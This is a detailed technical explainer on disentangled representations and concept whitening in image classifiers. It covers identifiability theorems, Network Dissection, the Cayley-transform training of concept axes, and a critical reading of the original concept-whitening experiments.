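Suppose a method recovers $z$ perfectly from unlabelled pictures. We could also describe the same pictures as generated from $h(z)$, by a generator that first undoes $h$. The distribution of pictures would be the same, so the method would still return $z$, which is completely entangled with respect to $h(z)$. We cannot tell from the pictures alone which description is true.

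The theorem concerns arbitrary ways of generating data, so a method can still succeed if it exploits some known structure in the data. The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect something similar to hold for dependent ones. They suggest further work using groups of pictures known to share a factor, or the order of frames in a video.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of mostly synthetic images. All six methods modify the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. One of them, DIP-VAE-I, penalises differences between the covariance matrix of those numbers and the identity matrix, so it is a form of whitening. DIP-VAE-I kept the correlations low, but no method was consistently better than the others at disentangling.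 The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

Labels make the striped and red example easy to solve. On the turned axes, the striped pictures average 0.71 and −0.71, which is the direction of the original stripes axis. (If most striped pictures were also red, the average would lean towards red.) A pair of pictures that differ only in stripes would give the same direction, since subtracting plain red from striped red gives 1.41 and −1.41. Concept whitening uses labelled example pictures to choose its rotation, so the theorem does not rule out success on its named axes, but the labels don't determine how to arrange the other axes.

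### Can factors be recovered without concept labels?

Two recent theorems recover factors under other assumptions. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, use no labels at all. They assume that each picture is $x = f(z)$, with far fewer factors than pixels, where $f$ is invertible and real-analytic (locally equal to a power series). After each factor has been converted to percentiles, $f$ must also extend to the edge of the factors' range without degenerating. There are three further conditions:

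- At every point, different factors change the picture in perpendicular directions: $\left(\partial f / \partial z_i\right)^T \left(\partial f / \partial z_j\right) = 0$ for $i \neq j$. They call this functional orthogonality.
- Let $f$ and $g$ be any two allowed generators of the same pictures. Scale the columns of their derivative matrices to length 1, which gives $Q_f$ and $Q_g$, and let $R = Q_f^T Q_g$ at the same picture. Wherever all derivatives of $R$ with respect to single factors are zero, to every order, all its mixed derivatives must be zero too.
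- The factors range over a bounded region without holes (formally, a simply connected one), which becomes a hypercube when each factor is rescaled separately by a continuous, strictly monotone function. This means that every combination of factor values is possible, though some may be rare.

Under these conditions, the pictures determine the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, even if the factors are statistically dependent. If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the third condition is unnecessary.

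Simon and colleagues illustrate the third condition with the position of a ball on a field. We can describe it by its distances along two sides, or by its distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions satisfy functional orthogonality. But on a rectangular field, the greatest distances from the centre occur only towards the corners, so not every distance is possible at every angle, and the condition selects the distances along the two sides. If the ball were confined to the curved end of a running track, the condition would select distance and angle.

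Simon and colleagues' result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although they present it as a challenge. Locatello and colleagues proved that some assumption about the data is necessary, and functional orthogonality is one such assumption. The twisted factors $h(z)$ in their proof would not generally change the picture in perpendicular directions, so under this assumption they are no longer an equally good description. The condition on $R$ is harder to assess, because it restricts every pair of allowed generators and nobody can check it by looking at a set of photographs.

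The theorem held up well on synthetic data built to satisfy its assumptions. Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on data with three, six or nine factors. All fitted the data about equally well, but only those with a penalty that favoured orthogonality reliably recovered the factors, often almost perfectly. They also tested a variational autoencoder on 3DShapes, a set of rendered images of simple coloured objects. When they removed the feature of the model that favours orthogonality, a disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18, although the original model's score varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.30).

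Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, do use labels, but only for classes such as "shark" and "turtle", not for concepts. They again assume that $x = f(z)$, where $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Some concepts depend on the class and others do not. Given the class, the class-dependent concepts are independent of each other and of the rest. All densities are smooth and positive, and the ranges of the variables are connected. To recover every class-dependent concept, they require the following:

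- For each such concept there is a group of two or more classes, exactly one of which has a link to it. The concept is also the only one with no link to any other class in the group. They call this structural diversity.
- The learned model has no more links between classes and concepts than the true one.
- For each class, there are as many sample points as it has linked concepts, and the derivatives of the concepts with respect to the class are linearly independent across those points. Let $T$ be a matrix with the same pattern of zeros as the function that converts the true derivatives into the learned ones. Multiplying the true derivatives at those points by $T$ must not produce any link that is absent from the learned model.
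- Take any set of concept values that has positive probability and isn't defined by the class-independent concepts alone. At least two classes must give it different probabilities.

The theorem then implies that each class-dependent concept can be recovered up to order and an invertible rescaling, and that the class-independent concepts can be separated from them as one block.

Structural diversity is a demanding condition. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, sharks are predators with sleek bodies that live in the ocean, and turtles have shells and live in the ocean. Comparing the two classes separates the shark's own concepts from the turtle's, but cannot separate "predator" from "sleek body", since turtles lack both. Adding a third class of sleek fish that do not hunt would make "predator" identifiable, because it would be the only shark concept missing from both turtles and the fish.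 If all dog breeds were defined by overlapping features such as "barks" and "furry", the theorem could not identify every concept.

Neither theorem requires a recovered factor to be something that people would name. For example, a set of plain colour patches might contain red, green and blue light in every combination of intensities. The three intensities also satisfy functional orthogonality, so they are the natural candidates for recovery, but people would sooner call the patches dark, pale or orange. Simon and colleagues argue that functional orthogonality matches how people distinguish concepts, which may often be right, but their theorem does not depend on this. When Zheng and colleagues applied their method to pictures of clothing, they found factors that they could describe as "sleeve length" and "heel height", but they chose these names after looking at how the pictures changed as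 each factor varied.

Both theorems are also about models fitted to the distribution of the pictures. An image classifier learns only to predict labels, so neither theorem guarantees anything about the axes of its hidden layers, whitened or not.

### Why a network may prefer some axes anyway

The activation function in an image classifier also distinguishes one rotation from another, because it acts on each axis separately. On the stripes and red axes above, setting negative values to zero turns the four pictures into (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are all different. On the turned axes, striped red becomes (1.41, 0), plain red becomes (0, 1.41), and both blue pictures become (0, 0), so no later layer can tell from these two axes whether a blue picture had stripes.

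If the activation function is applied after the rotation, the choice of axes affects what the network can compute. Training can then favour some axes over others, but these may not be the axes people would choose. For example, if the task were only to find red stripes, turned axis 1 would be ideal, because after the activation function it responds only to red stripes.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gave evidence that the axes of trained networks are special. It collected pictures labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit of a layer, it compared the places where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5% with the places labelled with each concept. A unit's score for a concept was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either. A unit that scored above 0.04, a lenient threshold, counted as a detector of that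 concept, and a layer's result was the number of different concepts its units detected.

They applied this to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which has 256 units, after training it to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Then they multiplied the layer's output by a random rotation and counted again. The count fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if concepts lay in most directions of the layer. Partial rotations also reduced the count, and larger ones reduced it more.

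The rotation destroyed no information, since the next layer could reverse it exactly. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a network could also learn to use the rotated representation. The researchers froze the lower layers of an AlexNet that classified scenes with 50.3% accuracy, and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with randomly rotated ones. They also repeated the rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detected concepts dropped considerably in both.

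This is good evidence that ordinary training puts more nameable concepts on the axes than in random directions, but it does not show that each axis responds to only one concept. A random direction in this layer mixes 256 units, so a unit that responds partly to one concept could easily match that concept better than a random direction does.

Bau and colleagues also trained AlexNet with batch normalisation at every convolutional layer. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detected concepts fell significantly. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because three ordinary networks with different random starting weights had similar counts to one another.

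Bau and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations and smooths out differences of scale, so that the network can easily rotate its axes during training. The effect would then resemble that of a random rotation. This is partly plausible, because axes with equal variance no longer stand out by their scale. But batch normalisation doesn't remove correlations or rotate the axes itself. The activation function also still acts on each axis separately, so the network cannot rotate its axes without changing what it computes. Bau and colleagues do not discuss this.

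A search for a rotation of the batch-normalised layer that restores the missing detectors could test this explanation. Such a rotation should exist if training merely turned the axes. If there is none, batch normalisation must have changed the layer in some other way, perhaps by altering how often each unit is active. Bau and colleagues report no such search. If their explanation is right, full whitening without a chosen rotation might leave even fewer detectors than batch normalisation does, because it also removes the correlations between units.

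## How does concept whitening assign concepts to axes?

Whitening leaves the rotation of a layer undetermined. Concept whitening chooses the rotation using a set of example pictures that someone supplies for each concept. Training turns the layer's axes so that pictures of the first concept score high on axis 1, pictures of the second on axis 2, and so on. The concept whitening layer replaces one batch normalisation layer, and the rest of the network keeps its usual design.

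### The example pictures

Chen and colleagues took most of their concepts from MS COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have marked 80 kinds of object with boxes. For "airplane", they cropped each photograph containing an airplane to the box around the airplane. For weather and materials, such as "warm" or "wood", they used scenes where all three human raters agreed on the attribute. The main training set was Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

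Cropping matters because most photographs show several concepts at once. *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, by Barton, Le and colleagues, extends the method to parts of birds, where uncropped pictures of beaks would usually also show tails and feet. In the paper's preliminary tests, redacting pictures instead of cropping them produced axes that detected their concepts less well. Cropping does not isolate a concept completely, since a rectangular crop of an airplane in flight still contains sky.

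### The objective

Let $\psi(z)$ be the whitened activation vector of a picture, and let $m_j$ be the average of $\psi(z)$ over the examples of concept $j$. The rotation is an orthogonal matrix $Q$ whose columns $q_1, \dots, q_d$ are the new axes. The layer outputs $Q^T\psi(z)$, so a picture's value on axis $j$ is $q_j^T\psi(z)$. With $k$ concepts, the objective is

$$\max_{q_1, \dots, q_k} \; \sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j^T m_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^TQ = I.$$

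Each term is the mean activation of one concept's examples on that concept's axis. The constraint keeps every axis at length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Without it, lengthening the axes could increase the sum indefinitely, and the output would no longer be white.

In the earlier example, the striped pictures average (0.71, −0.71) on the turned axes, and the red ones average (0.71, 0.71). If $Q$ is the identity matrix, the axes stay where they are and the sum is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. The best choice is $q_1$ = (0.71, −0.71) and $q_2$ = (0.71, 0.71), which gives 1 + 1 = 2 and recovers the original stripes and red axes.

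That example works because the two averages are perpendicular, and whitening can help make them so. Suppose that, in the two channels with a correlation of 0.8, one concept averages (2, 1) and another (1, 2). These directions are only 37 degrees apart, so no pair of perpendicular axes can point along both. Whitening moves the averages to (2.24, 0) and (0, 2.24), which are perpendicular. It won't make every pair of concepts perpendicular, but it removes the overlap caused only by a stretched cloud of activations.

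Chen and colleagues note that linear problems with quadratic constraints are generally NP-hard, meaning that no fast method is known for solving all of them exactly, so they improve $Q$ in small steps. With plain averages, however, finding $Q$ is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a closed-form solution. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) formulates a problem of this kind for whitened data.

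### The training loop

Training alternates between the main task and the rotation:

1. Take a mini-batch from the main dataset, compute its mean $\mu$ and whitening matrix $W$ with IterNorm, and pass $Q^TW(z - \mu)$ to the later layers.
2. Take one gradient step on the weights before and after the layer to reduce the error on the main task. Keep $Q$ fixed, and update the running averages of $\mu$ and $W$.
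3. After every 20th batch, take a mini-batch of examples for each concept and compute its average whitened activation, $\hat{m}_j$.
4. Build a matrix $G$ whose column $j$ is $-\hat{m}_j$ for the $k$ concepts and zero for every other axis. This is the gradient of the objective with its sign reversed, so reducing the loss increases the activations.
5. Smooth the gradient over time with $G' \leftarrow \beta G' + (1-\beta)G$, where $\beta$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and use $G'$ to update $Q$. Keep everything else fixed.

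The interval of 20 batches is a practical choice. In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) put a concept whitening layer in a network that predicts where a person in a simulated rescue mission intends to go. They updated $Q$ only every five epochs (passes through the main training data).

The concept examples directly change only the rotation $Q$. If the layer's activations do not distinguish airplanes from blue beds, no rotation can separate them. The examples can affect the other weights only indirectly, because the main task then trains those weights around the new axes. Barton and colleagues also use the concept examples to train only $Q$ in their extension, but suggest that training the rest of the network on the concept objective too might separate concepts better.

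### Why the Cayley transform keeps Q orthogonal

An ordinary gradient step, $Q - \eta G$ with step size $\eta$, would break the constraint. In the striped and red example, a step from the identity matrix with $\eta = 0.5$ would lengthen both axes from 1 to 1.40, so the variance on each axis would be 1.96 instead of 1.

The Cayley transform turns the gradient into a rotation. It first computes

$$A = GQ^T - QG^T,$$

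and then updates

$$Q_{\text{new}} = \left(I + \tfrac{\eta}{2}A\right)^{-1}\left(I - \tfrac{\eta}{2}A\right)Q.$$

(In the training loop, the smoothed gradient $G'$ takes the place of $G$.) Transposing $A$ reverses its sign, $A^T = -A$, which makes it skew-symmetric. Write $B = \frac{\eta}{2}A$ and $C = (I+B)^{-1}(I-B)$. The inverse always exists, because $x^TBx = 0$ for every vector $x$. If $(I+B)x$ were zero, then $x^T(I+B)x = \lVert x \rVert^2$ would be zero too, so $x$ would have to be zero. Transposing $C$ swaps the signs of $B$, and since $I+B$ and $I-B$ commute,

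$$C^TC = (I+B)(I-B)^{-1}(I+B)^{-1}(I-B) = I.$$

So $C$ is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. This holds for any step size, apart from rounding error.

In the example, a step of 0.5 turns both axes by 38.9 of the 45 degrees required to reach the best position, and raises the objective from 1.41 to 1.99. A step of 2 would turn them by 109.5 degrees, far past that position, and lower the objective to 0.86. Chen and colleagues found that a fixed learning rate did not work well, so they search for a good step size at each update. They also warn that the update stalls wherever $A = 0$, which can happen away from the best rotation. Most such points are probably saddle points, where the objective can still rise in some direction, and random variation between mini-batches helps the update escape them.

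Each update involves inverting $d \times d$ matrices. According to Chen and colleagues, it usually costs fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 inversions, and because it runs only every 20 batches they saw no significant slowdown. For very wide layers there is a cheaper version. Li, Li and Todorovic (2020), in *Efficient Riemannian Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold via the Cayley Transform*, rearrange the formula, which in the notation above becomes

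$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q - \tfrac{\eta}{2}A\,(Q + Q_{\text{new}}).$$

They start with a guess for $Q_{\text{new}}$, insert it into the right-hand side, and repeat. Their algorithm does this twice and needs only multiplications. The result is only approximately orthogonal, but the error is small if the step is small.

### From a feature map to one number

In a convolutional layer, each picture produces a vector at every location. The layer whitens and rotates each of these vectors in the same way, so the airplane axis becomes a map of where the picture resembles an airplane. The objective needs a single number per picture, however. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of getting one:

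- the mean of all values in the map
- the maximum
- the mean of the positive values
- the mean after max-pooling, which divides the map into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each

Suppose a 4 × 4 map has a value of 4 at one location, where there is a small object, and −0.2 at the other fifteen. A second map has 0.8 everywhere, as a faint texture might produce. With blocks of 2 × 2, the four methods give:

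| Reduction | Small object | Faint texture |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean of positives | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean after max-pooling | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The mean gives the object a very low value, while the maximum and the mean of positives give the texture a much lower value than the object. The mean after max-pooling captures both. Deeper layers have smaller maps and therefore fewer blocks, so there it behaves less like the mean and more like the maximum, which it equals when only one block is left. This suits image networks, since early layers mostly respond to colours and textures and later ones to whole objects.

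Chen and colleagues chose max-pooling after comparing AUCs for three concepts in an 18-layer residual network. In the second layer, the maximum performed poorly, with an AUC of 0.589 for "bed" against 0.692 for max-pooling. In the sixteenth layer, the mean was the weak method, with 0.853 for "bed" against 0.906 for max-pooling. Max-pooling was not always the best, but its AUC was within 0.02 of the best method's in all six comparisons. That makes it a sensible default, although three concepts are a small sample.

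This choice of formula, though unrelated to the concept, also affects what an early axis comes to represent. In the second layer, the top pictures for "bed" had warm colours when the score was the mean after max-pooling, but boundaries between colours when it was the maximum. The top pictures for "person" had dense textures when the score was the plain mean, but dark backgrounds with vertical lights when max-pooling was used.

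With max-pooling, the gradient for an axis uses only the vector at the location with the largest value in each block. These locations can change as the axis rotates, so the closed-form solution for plain averages no longer applies directly. The reduction itself does not affect the later layers, because they receive the full maps.

No reduction is needed when a layer already produces one vector per input. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies the same whitening and rotation to such vectors, taken from the penultimate hidden layer of a network that classifies crystals.

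### Converting a trained network

A concept whitening network can be made from an existing trained network. Chen and colleagues took networks that others had trained to recognise scenes, replaced one batch normalisation layer with a concept whitening layer, and kept the remaining weights. They then ran the training loop for one epoch, which was usually enough for the network to converge. The extra training is necessary because the later layers had learned to work with the old channels and now receive whitened and rotated ones.

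One epoch may be too short on a small dataset, because the number of updates to $Q$ depends on the number of batches. With batches of 64, ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs would give 1,000 updates per epoch, but a medical dataset of 7,000 pictures would give only five. Barton and colleagues used a set of bird photographs as well as Places365, and trained each network for 200 epochs.

### What the objective leaves out

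Chen and colleagues aim to give a concept's examples larger values on its axis and other pictures smaller ones. The objective includes only the first aim. It has no term for how strongly axis $j$ responds to examples of another concept, or for how much the other axes reveal about concept $j$.

For example, suppose one airplane axis gives airplanes an average activation of 3.0 and blue beds 2.5, while another gives airplanes 2.8 and blue beds 0. The second is the better airplane axis, but the first contributes more to the objective. A loss that trained the axis to classify pictures as airplane or not would count the blue beds as errors.

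Only whitening and orthogonality discourage such an axis. Whitening fixes the mean at 0 and the variance at 1, which limits how many inputs can have high values. If airplanes make up a fraction $p$ of the whitened inputs, their average on any axis can be at most $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. For $p$ = 1% this is 9.95. If an equally common group of blue beds has the same high value, the two groups together make up 2%, and the limit falls to 7.0. A rotation that separates airplanes from blue beds can therefore score higher, provided that the layer contains one. But if the main dataset, which is used for whitening, has no blue beds, an axis can respond to them without lowering the limit for airplanes.

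Orthogonality helps contain a concept on its own axis. With a single concept and plain averages, the best axis points along $m_1$. Every other axis is perpendicular to $m_1$, so the concept's examples average 0 on it. If those examples are representative of the concept in the main dataset, the pictures without the concept also average 0 on these other axes, because the overall mean is 0. A linear probe fitted by least squares then could not predict the concept from the other axes.

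A more flexible probe might still identify a concept from an axis on which its examples average 0. Suppose that half of the airplanes have a value of 2 on axis 7, the other half have −2, and everything else has 0. The airplanes average 0 on this axis, as orthogonality requires, but squaring the value identifies all of them. The concept examples are also usually crops from a different collection, so even their average may be only roughly 0 on the main dataset.

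### What the unassigned axes do

Most of the layer's axes have no assigned concept; with 512 channels and three concepts, 509 are unassigned. Their columns in the gradient are zero, but they still move because the Cayley update multiplies all of $Q$ by one rotation and the unassigned axes must stay perpendicular to the assigned ones.

Whitening left 130,816 free choices in such a layer. Three concepts fix at most 1,530 of them. The other 129,286 are rotations of the unassigned axes among themselves, which don't change the objective. The final position of these axes depends on where $Q$ started and on side effects of the updates, while training on the main task adapts the surrounding weights to that position. The unassigned axes carry the rest of the information the network uses to produce its answer, which can be nearly all of it.

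An axis with no assigned concept can still be informative. Chen and colleagues trained a network to recognise malignant skin lesions, with one axis for patients under 20 and another for lesions of at least 10 mm. When they shuffled the values of each of the 512 axes in turn, the 76th, which had no assigned concept, mattered most. In the ten pictures ranked highest on this axis, the parts that most affected its activation lay on the border of the lesion more consistently than they did for the six other axes examined. Doctors consider an irregular border an important sign of melanoma, so the axis may respond to irregular borders, but the dataset had no labels for them to test this.

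Barton and colleagues, whose team includes Rudin, regard the unassigned axes as a serious weakness, since the network can mix anything together on them. They divide the axes into groups, each for a broad concept such as "beak". A group contains axes for labelled kinds, such as "hooked beak", and at least one free axis. Pictures with only the broad label contribute a further term to the objective,

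$$\lambda \sum_{S} \frac{1}{n_S} \sum_{x \in X_S} \max_{j \in S} \, q_j^T \psi(x),$$

where $S$ is a group of axes, $X_S$ is its set of $n_S$ pictures, $\psi(x)$ is the whitened vector of picture $x$ after reduction, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term. Only the axis in the group that responds most to a picture counts, and it may be a free one.

Barton and colleagues tested this on the colour of birds' napes, with labelled axes for black, green, red and white. They also included blue napes, labelled only as "nape colour". The top pictures on the free axis shared a colouring that none of the labelled axes covered, which they take to be the blue napes. The term does not guarantee this, because a labelled axis could equally well have the highest response to a blue nape. It also does not keep other features off the axes, and several of the top pictures on the "green nape" axis showed birds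 in front of green leaves.

### How this differs from a concept bottleneck

The concept bottleneck of Koh and colleagues has no unassigned axes, so the later layers receive only the values of the concept units. With concept whitening, the later layers receive practically the same information as before, because a rotation is always reversible and whitening is reversible unless some direction has no variance.

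Unlike concept whitening, a concept bottleneck has a loss for each concept that penalises both high scores on pictures without the concept and low scores on pictures with it. Neither this loss nor the whitening objective directly penalises a unit for encoding information beyond its concept. Almudévar and colleagues add such a penalty to the bottleneck by also predicting each unit's value from its concept's label alone, so anything else the unit encodes counts as an error.

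In a talk on their method, Chen and colleagues criticise concept bottlenecks for not disentangling the concepts, but acknowledge that a doctor can correct a bottleneck's concepts when the model is wrong. Such corrections are less dependable after concept whitening, because the network can also use the unassigned axes. Holding every unit of a bottleneck constant would make the network give the same answer for every picture, but a network with only the three named axes of a 512-channel layer held constant might still classify most pictures correctly from the other 509.

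## What did the original experiments show?

Chen and colleagues tested concept whitening mainly on Places365, with objects cropped from MS COCO as the concepts, and then on photographs of skin lesions. They found almost no loss of accuracy and concluded that the axes represented concepts more purely than ordinary filters or fitted concept vectors do. The accuracy result is solid, but the evidence for purity is weaker because two of the three measures behind it would give the same values whichever way the axes pointed.

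### Accuracy

Chen and colleagues converted four networks already trained on Places365 and trained each for one more epoch. They did this five times, with three randomly chosen concepts each time, and averaged the results over the runs and over the position of the new layer. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the network's top choice among 365 kinds of scene was correct.

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
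|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

Going from three concepts to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point. The position of the layer mattered slightly more. ResNet18 scored about 54.0% with the new layer in most positions, but 53.5% with it in the 16th layer, one point below the original. Most of the results about axes come from the 16th layer, so one point is the fairer estimate of the accuracy lost. The small gains in ResNet50 and DenseNet161 may come from the extra epoch of training, since Chen and colleagues do not mention training the original networks for an extra epoch too.

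These accuracy results don't show what the axes mean. The later layers receive practically the same information as before, so a network with a layer aligned to meaningless sets of pictures would probably be about as accurate.

### Do the axes detect their concepts?

To measure detection, Chen and colleagues held back some of the crops of all 80 COCO objects. For the airplane axis, they counted airplane crops as positive and crops of the other 79 objects as negative, then computed the AUC. These are the results for ResNet18:

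| Concept | Layer 2 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Bed | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| Person | 0.757 | 0.966 |

In layer 16, a random airplane ranked above a random other object 99.3% of the time (an AUC of 0.993), which is strong evidence that the layer detects airplanes. Chen and colleagues also present the AUC as a measure of "concept purity", but it does not measure purity.

Pooling the 79 other objects into one AUC can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose each object has the same number of crops, and the axis separates airplanes perfectly from 78 of the others but not at all from kites. Kites make up 1/79 of the negatives, and airplanes score higher in half of those comparisons, so the AUC is 1 − 0.5/79 = 0.994, slightly better than the real axis's.

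A direction can also achieve a high AUC because it reflects other concepts as well as its own. In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) fitted directions for 256 concepts to a model that matches images with captions. One set came from differences between group averages, which include whatever tends to occur alongside the concept. Their own method estimates each concept's effect with the other labelled concepts held constant, and trains the model's output to keep the directions apart. The group-average directions detected concepts better (average AUC 0.907 against 0.868) but overlapped three times as much (0.171 against 0.057, where 0 means that all the directions are perpendicular).

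Chen and colleagues also compared their axes with filters and concept vectors from a standard network. They chose two groups of seven concepts at random and trained a network for each group at each of eight layers, 16 networks in all. For each concept, they computed the AUC of the concept-whitening axis, the best single standard filter, and the vectors fitted by two methods, including that of Kim and colleagues. Concept whitening generally had the highest AUC, though not for every concept in every layer.

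The comparison with concept vectors is not quite fair. To fit an airplane vector, Chen and colleagues used airplane crops as positives and random whole-scene pictures from the main dataset as negatives. A classifier can separate those two sets partly by telling close-ups from whole scenes. But the vector was then tested on separating airplane crops from other crops, where that difference doesn't help. Concept whitening was trained with six other sets of crops, each assigned its own perpendicular axis, which gave it some contrast between objects. Fitting the vectors with crops of other objects as negatives would have shown how much of concept whitening's advantage remains.

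The error bars show how much the AUC varied between five parts of the test set, not how much it would vary between training runs, so they don't settle this either.

### Two measures that ignore the axes

The most striking numbers in the 2020 paper concern similarity. For two activation vectors $x$ and $y$, the cosine similarity is $x \cdot y$ divided by both lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Chen and colleagues averaged it over all pairs of pictures from concepts $p$ and $q$, which gives $d_{pq}$, and then computed the ratio

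$$\frac{d_{pq}}{\sqrt{d_{pp}\,d_{qq}}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that pictures of different concepts are about as similar as pictures of the same concept. The concept whitening paper reports this ratio for the 16th layer of three versions of ResNet18. The first had ordinary batch normalisation, the second also had an auxiliary loss that trained the first few axes to classify the concepts, and the third had concept whitening with seven concepts.

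| Version | Average similarity between concepts | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Batch normalisation and auxiliary loss | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Concept whitening | 0.05 | 0.35 |

This is a large effect, but it belongs to the whitening. Rotating both vectors by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ leaves their product unchanged,

$$(Q^Tx)\cdot(Q^Ty) = x^TQQ^Ty = x \cdot y,$$

and their lengths too. Anyone could turn the finished layer's axes in any direction, so that no axis stood for anything, and the similarities would still be 0.05 and 0.35. (This is exact for the vectors at each location and for their plain averages, but not after max-pooling.) Zhou and Gerych make the same point about another method that rotates a model's output: a rotation preserves all angles, so it cannot reduce the overlap between concepts.

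In the earlier two-channel example, whitening alone reduces the cosine similarity between the two concept averages from 0.8 to 0, before a rotation is chosen.

Whitening also made the vectors for pictures of the same concept much less alike. Similarity within a concept fell from about 0.79 to about 0.14, estimated roughly by dividing the average similarity by the average ratio. In a layer with 512 dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that is typically about 0.04, positive or negative. The whitened vectors are therefore widely spread, though those for the same concept still tend to be somewhat closer together.

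Chen and colleagues conclude from the auxiliary-loss network that classifying concepts well does not separate them, and that whitening is crucial for pure concepts. The first conclusion is right, but the second is less certain because the auxiliary loss acts on only a few axes, while the similarity uses all 512. A network with a flawless airplane axis could still have a high average similarity because of the axes the loss did not train. The natural comparison would be the AUC of the trained axes in both networks, but Chen and colleagues do not report AUCs for the auxiliary-loss network. It is therefore unclear whether concept whitening aligns an axis any better than training that axis as a classifier.

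The other measure of this kind is the correlation between axes. On test pictures, many pairs of axes in the standard network were fairly strongly correlated, while almost all the correlations with concept whitening were close to zero in every layer tested. This result also comes from whitening, since the axes of a whitened layer stay uncorrelated after any rotation, as in the striped and red example.

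An almost black correlation chart doesn't prove that whitening was thorough. If every pair among 512 standardised axes had a correlation of just 0.05, the variance in the direction of their sum would be 1 + 511 × 0.05 ≈ 26.6, whereas whitening should make it 1.

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) describes the same situation for embeddings, the vectors that models use to represent words or images. Whitened embeddings that differ only by a rotation perform identically on tasks based on inner products, but their axes differ in interpretability. A measure of alignment therefore has to change when the axes rotate. Two measures that do are the AUC of a single axis and Bau and colleagues' count of concept detectors, which fell by 80% after a random rotation.

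### The missing control

Chen and colleagues report no network that uses whitening without the concept rotation. They compare only with batch normalisation, so every comparison tests whitening and rotation together.

The rotation almost certainly has some effect. Training assigned airplanes to a particular axis in advance, and that axis ended up with an AUC of 0.993, which would be very unlikely by chance in a layer with 512 axes. The missing control leaves open how much the rotation adds to whitening. The best unassigned axis of a whitened layer might detect airplanes nearly as well. A concept vector fitted afterwards in a whitened layer might also do just as well as a trained axis, in which case researchers could keep the whitening and choose concepts whenever they liked.

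Both possibilities would be easy to check. One could keep the trained network, replace $Q$ with a random orthogonal matrix, and find the best AUC among the new axes. One could also use the average whitened activation of each concept's training pictures as that concept's direction, and compute the direction's AUC. Training another network with whitening and a fixed $Q$ would show whether the rotation also changes what the other weights learn.

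A survey from Rudin's group, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), states that concept whitening "can fully disentangle" a layer with respect to a few chosen concepts. It defines disentanglement strictly, requiring all of the layer's signal about a concept to pass through that concept's neuron. Testing this requires a probe on the remaining axes, which the 2020 experiments did not include. They also did not test whether each concept's neuron carried information only about that concept. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found extra information in the concept representations of related models, and *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) uses scores for such impurity.

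### Does the network use the axes?

Chen and colleagues did test use, with the shuffling experiment mentioned earlier. Their concept importance score for axis $j$ is

$$CI_j = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}^{(j)}}{e_{\text{orig}}}.$$

Here $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's loss on the test pictures, and $e_{\text{switch}}^{(j)}$ is the loss after shuffling axis $j$. A score of 1 means that shuffling did not change the loss. To measure how much a concept matters for one kind of scene, such as airfields, the experiments used a loss that depends only on how well the network tells airfields from other scenes, with both groups weighted equally.

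In the 16th layer, the book axis scored clearly higher for libraries, and the airplane axis for airfields, than unrelated pairs, which scored close to 1. This is better evidence than any similarity measurement because it comes from changing the axis and observing the output. The later layers evidently use the airplane axis to recognise airfields, whatever the axis contains.

The size of a score is harder to interpret because it is a ratio and so depends on the starting loss. An increase in loss from 0.10 to 0.15 gives a score of 1.5, while the same increase from 1.00 gives 1.05, so scores for different kinds of scene are not directly comparable.

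Shuffling can also create combinations of values that no picture would produce. According to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), this makes permutation methods highly misleading when features depend on each other, because much of the score then comes from cases unlike anything in the training data. The problem remains after whitening, which removes correlation but not other kinds of dependence. On the turned axes, a picture with 1.41 on axis 1 always has 0 on axis 2. Shuffling axis 1 can pair 1.41 with 1.41, and the network's response to that vector is little guide to how it treats real pictures. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) introduces a statistical test that detects when permutation scores are unreliable for this reason.

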